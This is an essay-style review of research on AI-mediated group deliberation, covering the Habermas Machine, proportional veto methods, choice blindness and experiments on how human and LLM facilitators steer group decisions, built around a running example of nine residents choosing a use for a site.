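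They call their standard of fairness balanced justified representation. Suppose *n* people are to have a slate of *k* statements. The procedure matches each person to one statement, with about *n*/*k* people to each. The slate meets the standard if, for some such matching, there is no group of people, alternative statement and rating *θ* for which all of the following hold:

- The group has at least *n*/*k* members.
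- Every member of the group would rate the alternative at *θ* or higher.
- Every member rates the statement matched to them below *θ*.

The standard requires that when a group large enough to deserve a statement agrees on one it likes, at least one of its members gets a statement they like at least as much. The procedure looks for a statement that some *n*/*k* people would all rate highly, adds it to the slate, sets those people aside and repeats the search with the rest. Fish and colleagues prove that this always meets the standard against every statement anyone could possibly write, which an ordinary vote cannot guarantee. But the proof assumes that the model always finds the best statement and never mispredicts a rating.

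In August 2024, the researchers used GPT-4o to turn 100 US residents' views on abortion into five statements, then asked 100 other people to rate them. They matched 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible, and 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Simply asking GPT-4o for five representative statements did nearly as well, with 78. The more elaborate procedure had a clearer advantage in fairness. A slate would be unfair if 20 people all preferred the same alternative in the way defined above. The largest such group they found had five people for their slate and nine for the simpler one. But they checked only alternatives from the rival slate, so they could not confirm that either slate met the standard.

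Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, drop the assumption of a perfect model. Their guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. They also limit the total length of the slate and divide the space in proportion to support, so that a view held by one person in ten does not take up half the page. The procedure works without anyone knowing how large the errors are, but someone has to measure them to know how much of the guarantee remains.

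This does little for nine residents who need a single decision. A slate of three statements, one for each use of the site, would represent them perfectly without deciding which use to choose. If the slate has only one statement, *n*/*k* is nine, so an objection requires all nine residents. A statement in favour of the car park would then pass if even one resident gave it the top rating.

### The proportional veto core

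In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) look for a guarantee that suits a single statement. They adapt an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981, which gives every group of members a veto in proportion to its size. If 30 per cent of the members all prefer more than 70 per cent of the alternatives to a statement, they can block it. The statements that no group can block make up the proportional veto core.

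With unlimited possible texts, "70 per cent of the alternatives" has no obvious meaning. Chooi and colleagues therefore give each text a weight, which is the probability that the AI would write it. A group *T* out of *n* members blocks statement *a* if all of them prefer every statement in some set *S* to *a*, and

weight of *S* > 1 − |*T*|/*n* + *ε*,

where *ε* is a small margin of error. To find a statement that passes, the AI generates a batch of drafts, and randomly chosen members each strike out the one they like least until a single draft is left. With enough drafts, the survivor is very likely to be in the core, and the number needed does not grow with the size of the population.

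The weights in the proportional veto protect minorities. Suppose an AI writes 99 neutral summaries and one that insults a minority, and the members see the neutral ones as interchangeable. Under the Habermas Machine's voting rule, the insulting summary would win if a slight majority preferred it. Under the proportional veto, even a small minority can block it, because the 99 summaries it prefers make up nearly all the weight.

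But the weights also come from the AI. If it drafts statements for the park, housing and the car park equally often, all three options are in the core for the nine residents in the majority cycle, so the guarantee excludes none of them. If it drafts them unequally, the core can shrink to one option, and which one remains depends on the AI's drafting.

| Drafts for the park | Drafts for housing | Drafts for the car park | Only option left |
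|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 20% | Park |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | Housing |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | Car park |

When only 20 per cent of the drafts favour the car park, for example, the six residents who prefer housing to the car park can block the car park if the drafts they prefer to it carry more than a third of the total weight. Housing carries 40 per cent, so they block it. The six who prefer the park to housing block housing in the same way. Six also prefer the car park to the park, but the car park's 20 per cent is too little for them to block it. The residents' rankings are the same in every row. Chooi and colleagues use a simpler case in one of their proofs, with the voters split evenly between two options. They accept that the weights must be "broadly acceptable to the voters" and suggest basing them on what randomly chosen members would write.

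They also tested whether a language model could find common ground by itself, using simulated voters. For a mixed population, the statements it wrote were usually hard to block. For conservative voters on abortion, a model given only the topic scored 0.28 on average, where 0 means no group can block the statement. A randomly chosen statement scored 0.18, and a procedure based on vetoes scored 0.001. Adding descriptions of the voters lowered the model's score to 0.11. Because a language model also played the voters, these results are better evidence about the method than about real conservatives. Still, they suggest that the common ground a model proposes may suit some groups much better than others.

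Even with perfect weights, many statements may be in the core. Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing among them by Borda count but leave open which method is best. Substitution could happen at this step, because the AI, or whoever sets the tie-breaking rule, decides between statements that are all in the core.

Fish and colleagues propose a safeguard called "trust, but verify" for high-stakes uses of their method. Members vote on one another's statements alongside the AI's slate, and they adopt the slate only if none of their own statements shows it to be unfair. They would reject a slate that was worse than what they had written themselves, but the AI could still favour one fair slate over another.

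### Is there a group will to betray?

Some people go further and conclude that if the same views can lead to a park, housing or a car park, then what the nine want as a group does not exist until some procedure produces it. On this view, the AI cannot have replaced the group's will with its own tendencies, because there was no group will to replace.

Revel and Pénigaud argue that the collective will is indeterminate and does not exist independently of a procedure. Even individual preferences depend partly on how people are asked. A secret ballot protects people from pressure, while a public one makes them answerable to others. The two can give different results, and neither result is obviously the people's real will. Revel and Pénigaud worry more about people believing that an AI has got the people's will right than about the AI getting it wrong, because anyone who disagreed would then seem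 to be opposing the people. They would therefore use AI summaries to help a public understand itself, but not to make binding decisions.

However, they do not think all summaries are equally good. A reasonable representation of what a group wants has to change when its members' preferences change. In the shabby park example, all nine residents prefer the original park, so an AI that led them to the shabby one would have gone against something they agree on, whatever one thinks about collective wills. The proportional veto would also rule out the shabby park if the AI gave the original any real weight among its drafts. The members' views leave a range of permissible outcomes but exclude most conceivable uses of the site.

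Within that range, the residents had no collective preference between the park and housing, so the sceptics are right that they can't accuse the AI of misreporting one. But substitution requires only that the AI's dispositions settled a choice that the members' views left open. Although something had to settle that choice, it did not have to be the AI. If the nine had known that their votes formed a cycle, they could have talked for another hour, agreed on an order of voting or drawn lots.

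## Approval by the members

A short and plausible answer to the residents' question is that the decision is theirs because they voted for the park. People who sign a contract drafted by their solicitor have still made the contract, and Rousseau accepted laws drafted by an outsider. Approval is also easy to observe by counting hands.

One view is that a decision belongs to a group if its members know what they are voting on and are free to vote no, and enough of them vote yes. On this view, it doesn't matter where the text came from or what else the members might have approved. The Habermas Machine is the obvious test case because its developers trained it to write statements that people approve of and then measured how well it did.

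### How the machine writes a statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the system and their tests of it on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. The paper appeared in *Science*, and later work on AI mediators usually starts from it. Participants worked in groups of about five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One question took about fifteen minutes:

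1. Each member has five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes sixteen candidate statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the sixteen.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings by a voting rule called the Schulze method and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce a short menu of statements.
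5. The members rate and rank the statements on the menu, and the same voting rule picks a winner from their actual rankings.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner.
7. The system uses the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques to produce a menu of revised statements, which the members rank again.
8. Each member chooses between the best revised statement and the best initial one.

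Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an older Google DeepMind language model. The researchers trained the first on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on earlier participants' rankings. The second model gives every statement a score for each person. If two statements *a* and *b* have scores *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*), the model puts the chance that the person prefers *a* at

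1 / (1 + e^(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73 per cent.

The Schulze method compares statements two at a time and can resolve cycles. Suppose that, in the residents' cycle from the previous section, one housing supporter adopts the park supporters' ranking. The park now beats housing 7 to 2, housing beats the car park 6 to 3, and the car park beats the park 5 to 4. The method finds the strongest chain of wins between each pair of options, in each direction, where a chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its weakest win. The chain from the park to the car park runs through housing and has a strength of 6. The car park's direct win over the park has a strength of only 5, so the park wins, although five of the nine residents prefer the car park to it. The method also keeps near-copies of a statement from splitting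 its vote, which is useful when one model has written all the candidates.

### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator. The mediators received some training and were promised a generous bonus each time the group liked their statement best, but they were not professionals. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Neither the machine's statements nor the mediators' went through a round of critiques. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions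 or whether they included the minority's.

The machine's lead of twelve points over amateur mediators is modest, and the experiment does not show how a professional mediator would have done. Its developers consider speed the more important advantage, since the machine took seconds and the human mediators took minutes.

In three cohorts, members preferred the statement revised in response to their critiques to the initial one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. People may like a revision simply because they have put work into it, so the researchers ran 50 more groups in which some of the revised statements came from a version of the system that had not received the critiques. Members ranked the statements that drew on their critiques higher. This is the paper's best evidence that members did more than accept a text from outside, since their objections changed the text and they liked the result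 better.

The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so an 80–20 split scores 60 and an even split scores 0. The score rose by about eight points on average, and in one cohort the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. The score did not rise in 75 groups whose members read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. But opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the effect may come from this kind of mediation and have little to do with AI.

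To find out whose opinions the statements reflected, the researchers used software that places a text on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated what mix of the members' opinions would put the group statement where it was, roughly

statement ≈ *w* × minority opinions + (1 − *w*) × majority opinions.

The minority made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average. Its weight *w* was 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 after the critiques, so the revised statements gave the minority somewhat more weight than its share of the group. The members themselves moved more often toward the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of the divided rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

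These weights show which views a statement favors, but not whether it represents anyone's reasons accurately. A draft could give full weight to the night worker's wish for parking and still wrongly attribute it to convenience.

The researchers then repeated the procedure with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, ethnicity, region and other respects. The participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks, without the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally hears. The groups all discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion shifted in a similar direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent.

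Every group had the same mediator, so one possible explanation is that the mediator pushed them. The researchers tested whether groups moved further towards a position when the mediator's statements leaned further towards it than the group's middle opinion did, and found no clear link (p = 0.15). This is some reassurance, but no other mediator worked from the same opinions, and substitution is hard to rule out without that comparison.

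### What the critics say

The members of these groups could rank the statements that the machine wrote but could not propose their own. Because a ranking always has a winner, the procedure would have produced a group statement even if all five members had disliked every option.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, reply on the developers' behalf that in real use the machine's texts are proposals that people can criticise, refine, and then approve or reject. That would be an improvement on the experiments. They also suggest showing members the predicted rankings so that people can correct the system's mistakes about them. But they concede that the 2024 system had no special mechanism for making the candidate statements diverse, beyond avoiding exact duplicates. Every statement offered to members had also won a simulated election among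 the same predicted voters, which probably made the statements more alike. If they all favour the park, the members' votes only decide how to word the case for it.

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine is built to seek agreement, so the process can't end with the members finding that their positions are irreconcilable, even when they are. On Palomo Hernández's reading, Habermas himself asks only that speakers be open to agreement, not that they reach it. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also has doubts about the kind of agreement an AI "generator of consensus" produces and about what it could mean for people's autonomy. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, takes these critiques to share the view that members' endorsement is not a sufficient measure of how good a deliberation was.

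The developers reply that they mean "common ground" in a weaker sense, as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. A group statement could say what the members agree and disagree on, and a later meeting could start from there. This is a fair reply about what such a system could do, but the existing one selects texts by predicted approval, so it will report a disagreement only when it predicts that the members would rank such a report highly.

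Selecting for approval can also reward vagueness. Tessler, Evans and colleagues worry that in large groups it might lead to short, bland statements. All nine residents would sign a statement that the site should serve the whole neighbourhood, but it would not help the council decide what to build.

Two of Palomo Hernández's other charges are weaker. The charge that the machine follows a utilitarian logic and maximises the group's total satisfaction fits a predecessor from 2022 better than the 2024 system, which combines rankings. Palomo Hernández also objects that the members had no control over the agenda, because a language model wrote the questions and the developers vetted them, but accepts that a group could bring its own question to the same tool.

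The most important objection for authorship may be that the members never address one another and only exchange messages with the machine. In *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post for Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra compares this to people isolated in pods and doubts that it counts as deliberation. Sætra also points out that the researchers did not measure whether members came to respect or trust each other more. On Habermas's own account, the members should convince one another, but here they cannot ask each other questions.

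The developers call the method caucus mediation, after human mediators' practice of meeting each party in private. They accept that it loses some trust and empathy, but argue that people may speak more frankly when nobody is watching. Participants mostly reported that they had influenced the outcome, and almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure.

None of the experiments compares the machine with an actual conversation. In the groups without a mediator, reading one another's opinions did not reduce division, as a defender could point out, but those members could only rate the opinions, not reply to them. Private mediation also limits what we can learn from a member's approval, because she has not read what the other four wrote. She can judge whether the statement fits her own view, but not whether it is fair to them.

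### Two statements with eight approvals each

Suppose the residents' AI could have drafted either of two statements. One proposes a park with a few parking spaces along one edge. The other proposes affordable flats with a small courtyard and a few parking spaces. There is room for only one of these projects. Each resident would vote on whichever statement the AI presented.

| Residents | Vote on the park statement | Vote on the housing statement |
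|---|---|---|
| Seven | Yes | Yes |
| One, who lives opposite the site | Yes | No |
| One, whose daughter can't afford her rent | No | Yes |
| Total in favour | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

If approval by eight members is enough to make a decision the group's own, then either the park or the housing would have been the residents' own decision. The choice between them depended on which statement the AI drafted.

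A yes vote means only that a resident finds a statement good enough, and people can find two statements good enough while much preferring one of them. If seven of the nine residents are indifferent between the park and housing, little is lost by approving the park. But all seven might prefer housing. Eight of the nine would then rather have housing, even though the group approved the park by 8 votes to 1. The vote on the park would have been the same if all seven had preferred the park.

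When two statements each get approval from eight of nine people, at least 8 + 8 − 9 = 7 people must have approved both. In general, if *a* people out of *n* approve one statement and *b* approve the other, at least *a* + *b* − *n* approve both. As approval for the two statements rises, so does the minimum number of people whose votes don't show which one they prefer.

The problem gets worse as the drafter becomes more skilful. A clumsy drafter might find only one text that eight residents would sign, in which case their views have largely settled the matter. A very skilful one might find such a text for the park, for housing and perhaps even for the car park. The Habermas Machine's developers removed parts of it to see which mattered, and found that the simulated election, which selects drafts for predicted approval, did most to win members' endorsement. An experienced human mediator has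 the same skill, but few could test sixteen drafts on five people without their knowing.

Accepting a decision means being willing to live with it and be bound by it, which is different from authoring it. Eight residents accepted the park, but finding out whether they also chose it over housing requires looking at what happened before the vote.

### Defending answers one never gave

The approval view also assumes that people can tell whether a text matches their views. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested this with a conjuring trick in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate twelve moral statements, then to read out some of their answers and explain them. Between the two steps, a hidden slip of paper reversed two of the statements, so someone who wanted to forbid mass surveillance of e-mail, for instance, now appeared to want to permit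 it. They found that 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals and often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said.

Psychologists call this choice blindness. People with strong opinions were more likely to notice the reversals, but even when they had picked either end of the scale, they missed nearly a third of them.

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, used a similar trick during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. They secretly changed about seven of each participant's answers to twelve questions that divided the left from the right. When asked to explain some of the changed answers, participants corrected only 22 per cent of them, and 92 per cent of participants then endorsed a total score that did not match their original position. Their voting intentions moved towards the false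 score by an average of 16 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, compared with a shift of about 2 millimetres in a control group. The paper's finding that 48 per cent were open to switching sides is less impressive than it sounds, because it includes people who were undecided both before and after.

The effect on voting did not reappear in Argentina. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*) ran the experiment before the 2015 presidential election, with 56 people face to face and more than 3,000 online. People again missed over half of the changed answers, but nobody in the face-to-face group switched candidates. Online, 5 per cent of those with changed answers switched, compared with 3.9 per cent of the control group. The online participants were also less confident in the changed answers, including those they did not correct,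 which suggests they sensed something was wrong.

The experiments suggest that people are bad at noticing when someone misreports their opinion on an issue, but that larger loyalties are harder to shift. *Depolarizing American voters*, a similar study in the United States, found that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least briefly. It attributes this to people inferring their reasons from the answers they appear to have given.

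These results depended on participants being deceived into believing that they were looking at their own answers, whereas the members of the Habermas Machine's groups knew that an algorithm had written the statements. The experiments are therefore more relevant to the parts of a summary or statement that tell a member what he said, and they do not show that people will sign whatever an AI puts in front of them. The man who works nights let "convenience" pass, and by the next meeting he might be defending it, though a careless human secretary could have the same effect on him.

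Choice blindness also makes one of the 2024 results harder to interpret. In two-thirds of the rounds, participants said afterwards that the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written. All of them would have voted to approve the statement, but some had probably learned from it, while others may have mistaken it for their own view and then found reasons to support it.

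### When members lose the vote

In most groups, some members end up with a decision they voted against. Political scientists call these members' willingness to accept the decision as legitimate "losers' consent." If the losers regularly refuse to go along with the group's decisions, the group will not be able to run its own affairs for long.

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI could help with this. They had 181 people in the United States vote on three proposals, including one to raise the federal minimum wage to 30 dollars an hour. Before voting, half of them talked to an AI interviewer for about 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. After voting, about half saw a chart of other participants' positions, which an AI had predicted from their interviews, and could listen to recordings of these people describing the experiences behind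 their views. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

People who saw the chart trusted the decisions more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and felt they understood them better (by 0.77). They were also somewhat more willing to comply (by 0.34), but that result is less certain (p = 0.06). Their support for the policies did not measurably change. They were more prepared to accept decisions they still disagreed with, which is what losers' consent requires. The interview made people feel more heard but had little effect on their trust. The chart raised trust less among people who had been interviewed, and Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people may have felt more invested and so resented losing more.

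The researchers had arranged for everyone to lose. Whichever way people voted, the screen reported the opposite result, and the chart showed a selection of profiles that fitted it. This is a reasonable way to study losers, and it also shows that people can accept a decision they did not make. The participants had no chance of getting the result they voted for, yet the chart increased their trust in the process and, less certainly, their sense that their input had mattered. Some suspected that the vote percentages were not real. The profiles were genuine even though the result was false, and one participant was reassured that the profiles were real by hearing their own recorded voice.

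An honest version of the chart could be valuable because it would help the losing residents understand why others disagreed with them. But if the residents' AI steered the group toward choosing a park and then presented moving testimony from park supporters, the losing residents might accept the result just as readily. Their acceptance is therefore poor evidence that the residents, rather than the AI, made the decision.

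### Rejecting, amending and comparing

If the members could really have said no, a yes vote is still evidence that they prefer the statement to whatever would have followed a rejection. The vote blocks plans that too many members find worse than that alternative, which protects the residents from the AI's worst drafts. Approval also creates a commitment. On Gilbert's account, the nine members now owe it to one another to stand by the park, whoever thought of it.

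The residents will reject few plans if the alternative is a vacant site that everyone is tired of. If rejection would instead lead to another hour of discussion and a new draft, they will compare the plan with what they might get in that hour. Fewer plans can then pass, and the outcome depends more on the residents' views. But if rejecting a plan is too easy, a group can end up approving nothing.

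A power to amend lets members change the draft instead of only accepting or refusing it. The critiques in the Habermas Machine are a mild form of this, and in the experiments members rated the text higher after it was revised in response to them. But members wrote the critiques privately, and the machine determined how to use them. Zaghouani proposes a stronger version in which members could challenge any clause that misrepresents them, normally up to three times a round, with more challenges for people whose views have little representation. Each clause would link to the contributions behind it, and the system would test a link by rewriting the clause without that contribution. Members could also veto the final text. So far this is only a design, and it would be a lot of work for nine people on a weekday evening. A simpler rule would let any resident propose a change of wording and have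 the others vote on it, as many committees already do.

Comparing statements helps most with the choice between the park and housing, because it lets the residents make that choice. The AI could draft the best statement it can for each of the three uses of the site, and the residents could discuss the statements and then vote. The Habermas Machine's groups already ranked several statements, so the main change would be to have each statement support a different use of the land.

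A vote between options may well produce a smaller majority than a vote on a single proposal. Residents who would have approved the park by 8 to 1 might choose it over housing by only 5 to 4, leaving four of them disappointed. A council that wants to avoid controversy would probably prefer the first result, although the second is better evidence that the residents chose a park. The AI could still bias the comparison by making one draft more attractive than the others, so it would help if the supporters of each option could rewrite its statement before the vote.

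## How far facilitators change what groups decide

The residents can't learn from their vote what they would have decided with a different facilitator. Suppose they could hold the same evening twice, once with facilitator A and once with facilitator B, with no memory of the first meeting during the second. Suppose nine car commuters with nowhere to park could do the same.

| | Facilitator A | Facilitator B |
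|---|---|---|
| The nine residents | Park | Housing |
| The nine commuters | Car park | Car park |

Responsiveness is how much the decision differs between groups with the same facilitator. Under A, the residents choose a park and the commuters choose a car park, so the outcome depends on what the members think. Steering is how much the decision differs between facilitators when the group and its views stay the same. The residents choose a park under A and housing under B. In the notation used earlier for substitution, responsiveness is how much O(V, D) changes when only V changes, and steering is how much it changes when only D changes.

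A responsive facilitator can still steer a group, and how far depends on the group as well as the facilitator. Both facilitators in the table are responsive, but the residents' result depends on which one they get. The commuters get the same result with either facilitator because their views leave only one acceptable outcome.

The same group can't make a decision twice under identical conditions with different facilitators, so researchers assign facilitators to many groups at random and compare the average results. This can estimate steering across all the groups, but it cannot show how much any one group was steered. Averages can also hide steering in opposite directions. If a facilitator settles every decision by pushing half of the groups towards parks and the other half towards housing, the average effect is zero.

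### Discussion leaders in São Tomé

The best-known experiment of this kind involved human facilitators in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off the coast of Central Africa. The country held a national series of public meetings on its economic priorities, including what to do with oil revenue, and the organisers randomly assigned civil society figures and public officials to lead them. *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) estimates that differences between leaders accounted for more than a third of the variation in the meetings' conclusions on many questions.

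This figure, called R², is not the share of decisions that leaders changed. Humphreys and colleagues explain how to read it with a simple model of a choice between two options. Without interference, a group would choose option 1 with probability *q*. A share *α* of the leaders prefer option 1. When a leader dislikes what the group is about to choose, the leader manages to reverse it with probability *β*. The model gives

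R² = *α*(1 − *α*)*β*² / (*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* = (1 − *β*)*q* + *βα*

is the share of meetings that end with option 1. Whatever the values of *q* and *α*, R² never exceeds *β*. So if leaders account for a third of the variation, they can get their way at least a third of the time when they want to.

The true figure may be much higher. If groups and leaders are both evenly split between the options, R² equals *β*², and an R² of one third means that leaders who dislike the group's choice reverse it about 58 per cent of the time. They dislike the choice in only half of the meetings, so they reverse about 29 per cent of all decisions.

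Chance, however, inflates the estimate. With a limited number of meetings, those run by the same leader will sometimes resemble one another by luck. If 35 leaders with no influence ran 150 meetings, they would still appear to account for about 23 per cent of the variation. After allowing for differences between places, Humphreys and colleagues found that the differences between leaders were statistically significant for nine of twelve outcomes at the 10 per cent level, and for seven at the 5 per cent level. Leaders did influence the outcomes, but "over a third" is a less secure minimum than the model alone would suggest.

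Leaders could affect answers without pushing their own opinions. Answers differed by the leader's gender on two issues and by the leader's age on two others, and these characteristics accounted for 10 to 20 per cent of the variation. People may say different things in front of an older official than in front of a young woman.

Because the leaders also reported the results of their meetings, the experiment could not fully separate their effect on the discussion from their effect on the report. Participants' private opinions did not move significantly in any one direction, except on tax, where the average preferred rate fell from 16 to 11 per cent. Leaders may have influenced the meetings' reported results more than participants' beliefs, although the average would also have stayed the same if different leaders had moved opinions in opposite directions.

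### Tanzania's passive facilitators

Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (*Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, 2020) designed an experiment with the São Tomé result in mind. They ran it in Tanzania, which had recently found large reserves of natural gas. In April 2015 they brought 370 people from a nationally representative sample to Dar es Salaam for two days to discuss whether to export the gas and how to use the money. They randomly assigned both participants and facilitators to 25 groups of about fifteen people.

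The researchers tried to leave the facilitators little room for influence. They told the facilitators to encourage people to speak and never to give their own opinions. The groups did not vote or look for agreement. Participants gave their views privately, by phone, some weeks later.

Participants' support for exporting the gas rose by 0.27 and their support for handing out the revenue in cash fell by 0.29, on scales where one unit is a standard deviation of public opinion. People who had only watched an information video showed no such changes. But the participants did not move towards their facilitators' views. For each extra unit by which a facilitator had favoured a policy beforehand, participants ended up 0.023 units more in favour (standard error 0.026). This result is compatible with no effect and makes an effect much above 0.07 unlikely.

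The facilitators and independent note-takers also described the tone of each discussion. Their descriptions followed the participants' own final opinions almost one for one (0.93 and 0.92), which is good evidence of responsiveness. One of the two sets of reports had a significant negative link with the facilitators' opinions, so those reports tended in the opposite direction. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which set this was, and the text describes both as showing no relationship.

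Sandefur and colleagues conclude that good design can overcome the risk found in São Tomé. That is a reasonable conclusion, but the two experiments differ in several ways, and comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered. The Tanzanian test was also narrower. Each facilitator led only one session per topic, so the researchers could not estimate a facilitator's overall effect, which the São Tomé experiment could. They could check whether people moved towards the facilitator's prior opinion and whether groups ended up further apart than chance would explain, and they found neither.

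The nine residents' situation is closer to the São Tomé case, because they need a single answer and their AI both runs the discussion and writes up the result. The Tanzanian design avoids the problem partly because its groups don't have to decide anything.

### Moderators told to take a side

In both countries the facilitators brought their own opinions. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, assigned the opinions too. They let 107 students in a political science class make a binding decision about their own course requirements. The students discussed the choices in groups of about five. Some moderators stayed neutral, while others argued for an option the researchers had picked at random. The students did not know they were in an experiment.

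On written work, 83 per cent of students with neutral moderators voted for three short papers, and 17 per cent preferred one short paper and a longer final one. Moderators who argued for the less popular choice raised its support by 20.5 percentage points, while those who argued for the popular choice raised its support by 14 points, out of a possible 17. On exams, 94 per cent of students with neutral moderators wanted a midterm and a final that covered only part of the course. Support for that option was about 20 points lower where moderators argued for a single cumulative exam.

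The study had only about twenty groups, so these figures are rough. But a 20-point shift is nearly two votes out of nine, and two votes would decide most close contests. Spada and Vreeland could not tell whether students responded to the moderator's arguments or to the endorsement. The distinction matters for authorship because a student who finds an argument convincing has her own reason for her choice.

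Open advocacy is easy to notice. One of the two researchers watched moderators of the participatory budget in Porto Alegre, Brazil, interrupt, shout, arrange the agenda strategically and even threaten participants. An AI told to be neutral will do none of this, so any steering it did would have to be less visible.

### Three charities and five minutes

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, looked for steering of this quieter kind. They had 879 people, in groups of three, decide how to divide a real donation budget of 7,200 dollars among nine charities. Each group completed three rounds, with three of the charities in each:

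1. Each member privately divides 100 per cent of a budget among the three charities.
2. The group discusses the split by text for up to five minutes.
3. Each member privately divides the budget again.

The researchers scored each group's agreement from 0 to 100 by comparing its members' disagreement with the amount expected by chance. Groups that agreed more had more say over the final donations, so members had a reason to look for common ground.

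The first study, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators, each given the same short instructions. It had no groups without a facilitator. The second study, with 675 people, used only Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every group had one round without a facilitator, one with a summarising facilitator and one with a principles-based facilitator. The summarising facilitator recapped what people had said. The principles-based one watched for problems, such as one person dominating or everyone agreeing too fast, and intervened with a question or a prompt.

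| Second study, averages per round | No facilitator | Summarising AI | Principles-based AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement score | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Share given to the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words written by the AI | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality (variance in members' number of messages) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
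| "I felt heard and understood", out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither facilitator had a significant effect on agreement, but both reduced the money that groups gave to the Global Fund for Women, which funds women's rights organisations. With three charities in each round, an equal share is 33 per cent, so a fall of 5.5 points is about a sixth of that. Someone who measured only agreement would have concluded that the AI made no difference.

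Participants preferred having the AI, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion" because members' contributions were no more equal than before. The summarising AI also wrote more words than the three members combined, who averaged 128. In the first study, Gemini wrote 539 words per round, while the members wrote 116.

The evidence for the illusion is somewhat mixed. When participants rated how heard they had felt after each round, they gave the AI rounds slightly lower scores than the round without AI. They mentioned inclusion at the end, when explaining why they had preferred one of the AI facilitators. Even then, it came second to better structure among those who preferred the summarising AI, and second to good questions among those who preferred the other. Counting messages also doesn't capture everything people mean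 by inclusion. A quiet member whose one remark the AI repeats to the group may have had more influence than the count suggests.

People who said at the start that the allocation mattered to them had the most reason to care about steering, yet they were less likely to prefer the round without AI (a correlation of −0.32).

### How repeating a proposal can change the result

In the second study, the researchers told both facilitators not to introduce ideas of their own. The researchers suggest that the AI still steered groups by repeatedly restating splits that members had proposed, including unusual ones. Psychologists use the term anchoring for this effect, in which a number one person mentions in passing can become the group's starting point once a facilitator sets it out neatly for everyone.

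One conversation from the first study shows how a facilitator might change a group's decision. Three people were dividing money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. The first had given the animal charities 40 per cent each and the orphans 20. Another had given the orphans nothing, but was happy to change. Gemini repeated both splits, and the first person offered to go up to 50 and 50 as well. Gemini then asked whether the group would accept 50–50–0, and asked twice more until everyone had agreed. All three had favoured animals from the start, and afterwards they gave their own reasons for the result, so they might have chosen this split without Gemini. But nobody had argued for leaving out the orphans before Gemini put that option to the group.

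In another conversation, GPT-5 mini began by offering three ready-made splits and then averaged the replies. When one participant accepted the first average, the model counted it as that participant's own view in the next calculation. The group ran out of time without agreeing, but by then the average had partly replaced what the participant had asked for. Human secretaries do the same when they treat "fine by me" as a person's considered position.

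Anchoring explains how restating numbers could move a result, but not why both facilitators moved money away from the same charity. That would require low proposals for the Global Fund for Women to come up more often than high ones, or to have more influence once repeated. Parisi and colleagues also found larger shifts for charities whose allocations varied more across unfacilitated groups. This fits their explanation, since discussions of those charities contain more unusual proposals to repeat. But chance would also produce larger shifts for these charities, because averages of more variable numbers differ more from one another. A direct test would compare the same AI with a version allowed to summarise reasons but not to repeat numbers.

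### How much weight the charity result can bear

The researchers had planned the test of agreement in advance, but the search for steering, which compared allocations to each charity, was exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were eighteen chances to find a difference, though luck alone would rarely produce one with a p-value below 0.001 in eighteen attempts. A bigger concern is that the test may have counted people rather than groups. Three people who have just agreed on a split are not three independent pieces of evidence, so counting them separately would make the result look more certain than it is. The comparison also used only final allocations, so it includes any chance difference in what members wanted before they talked.

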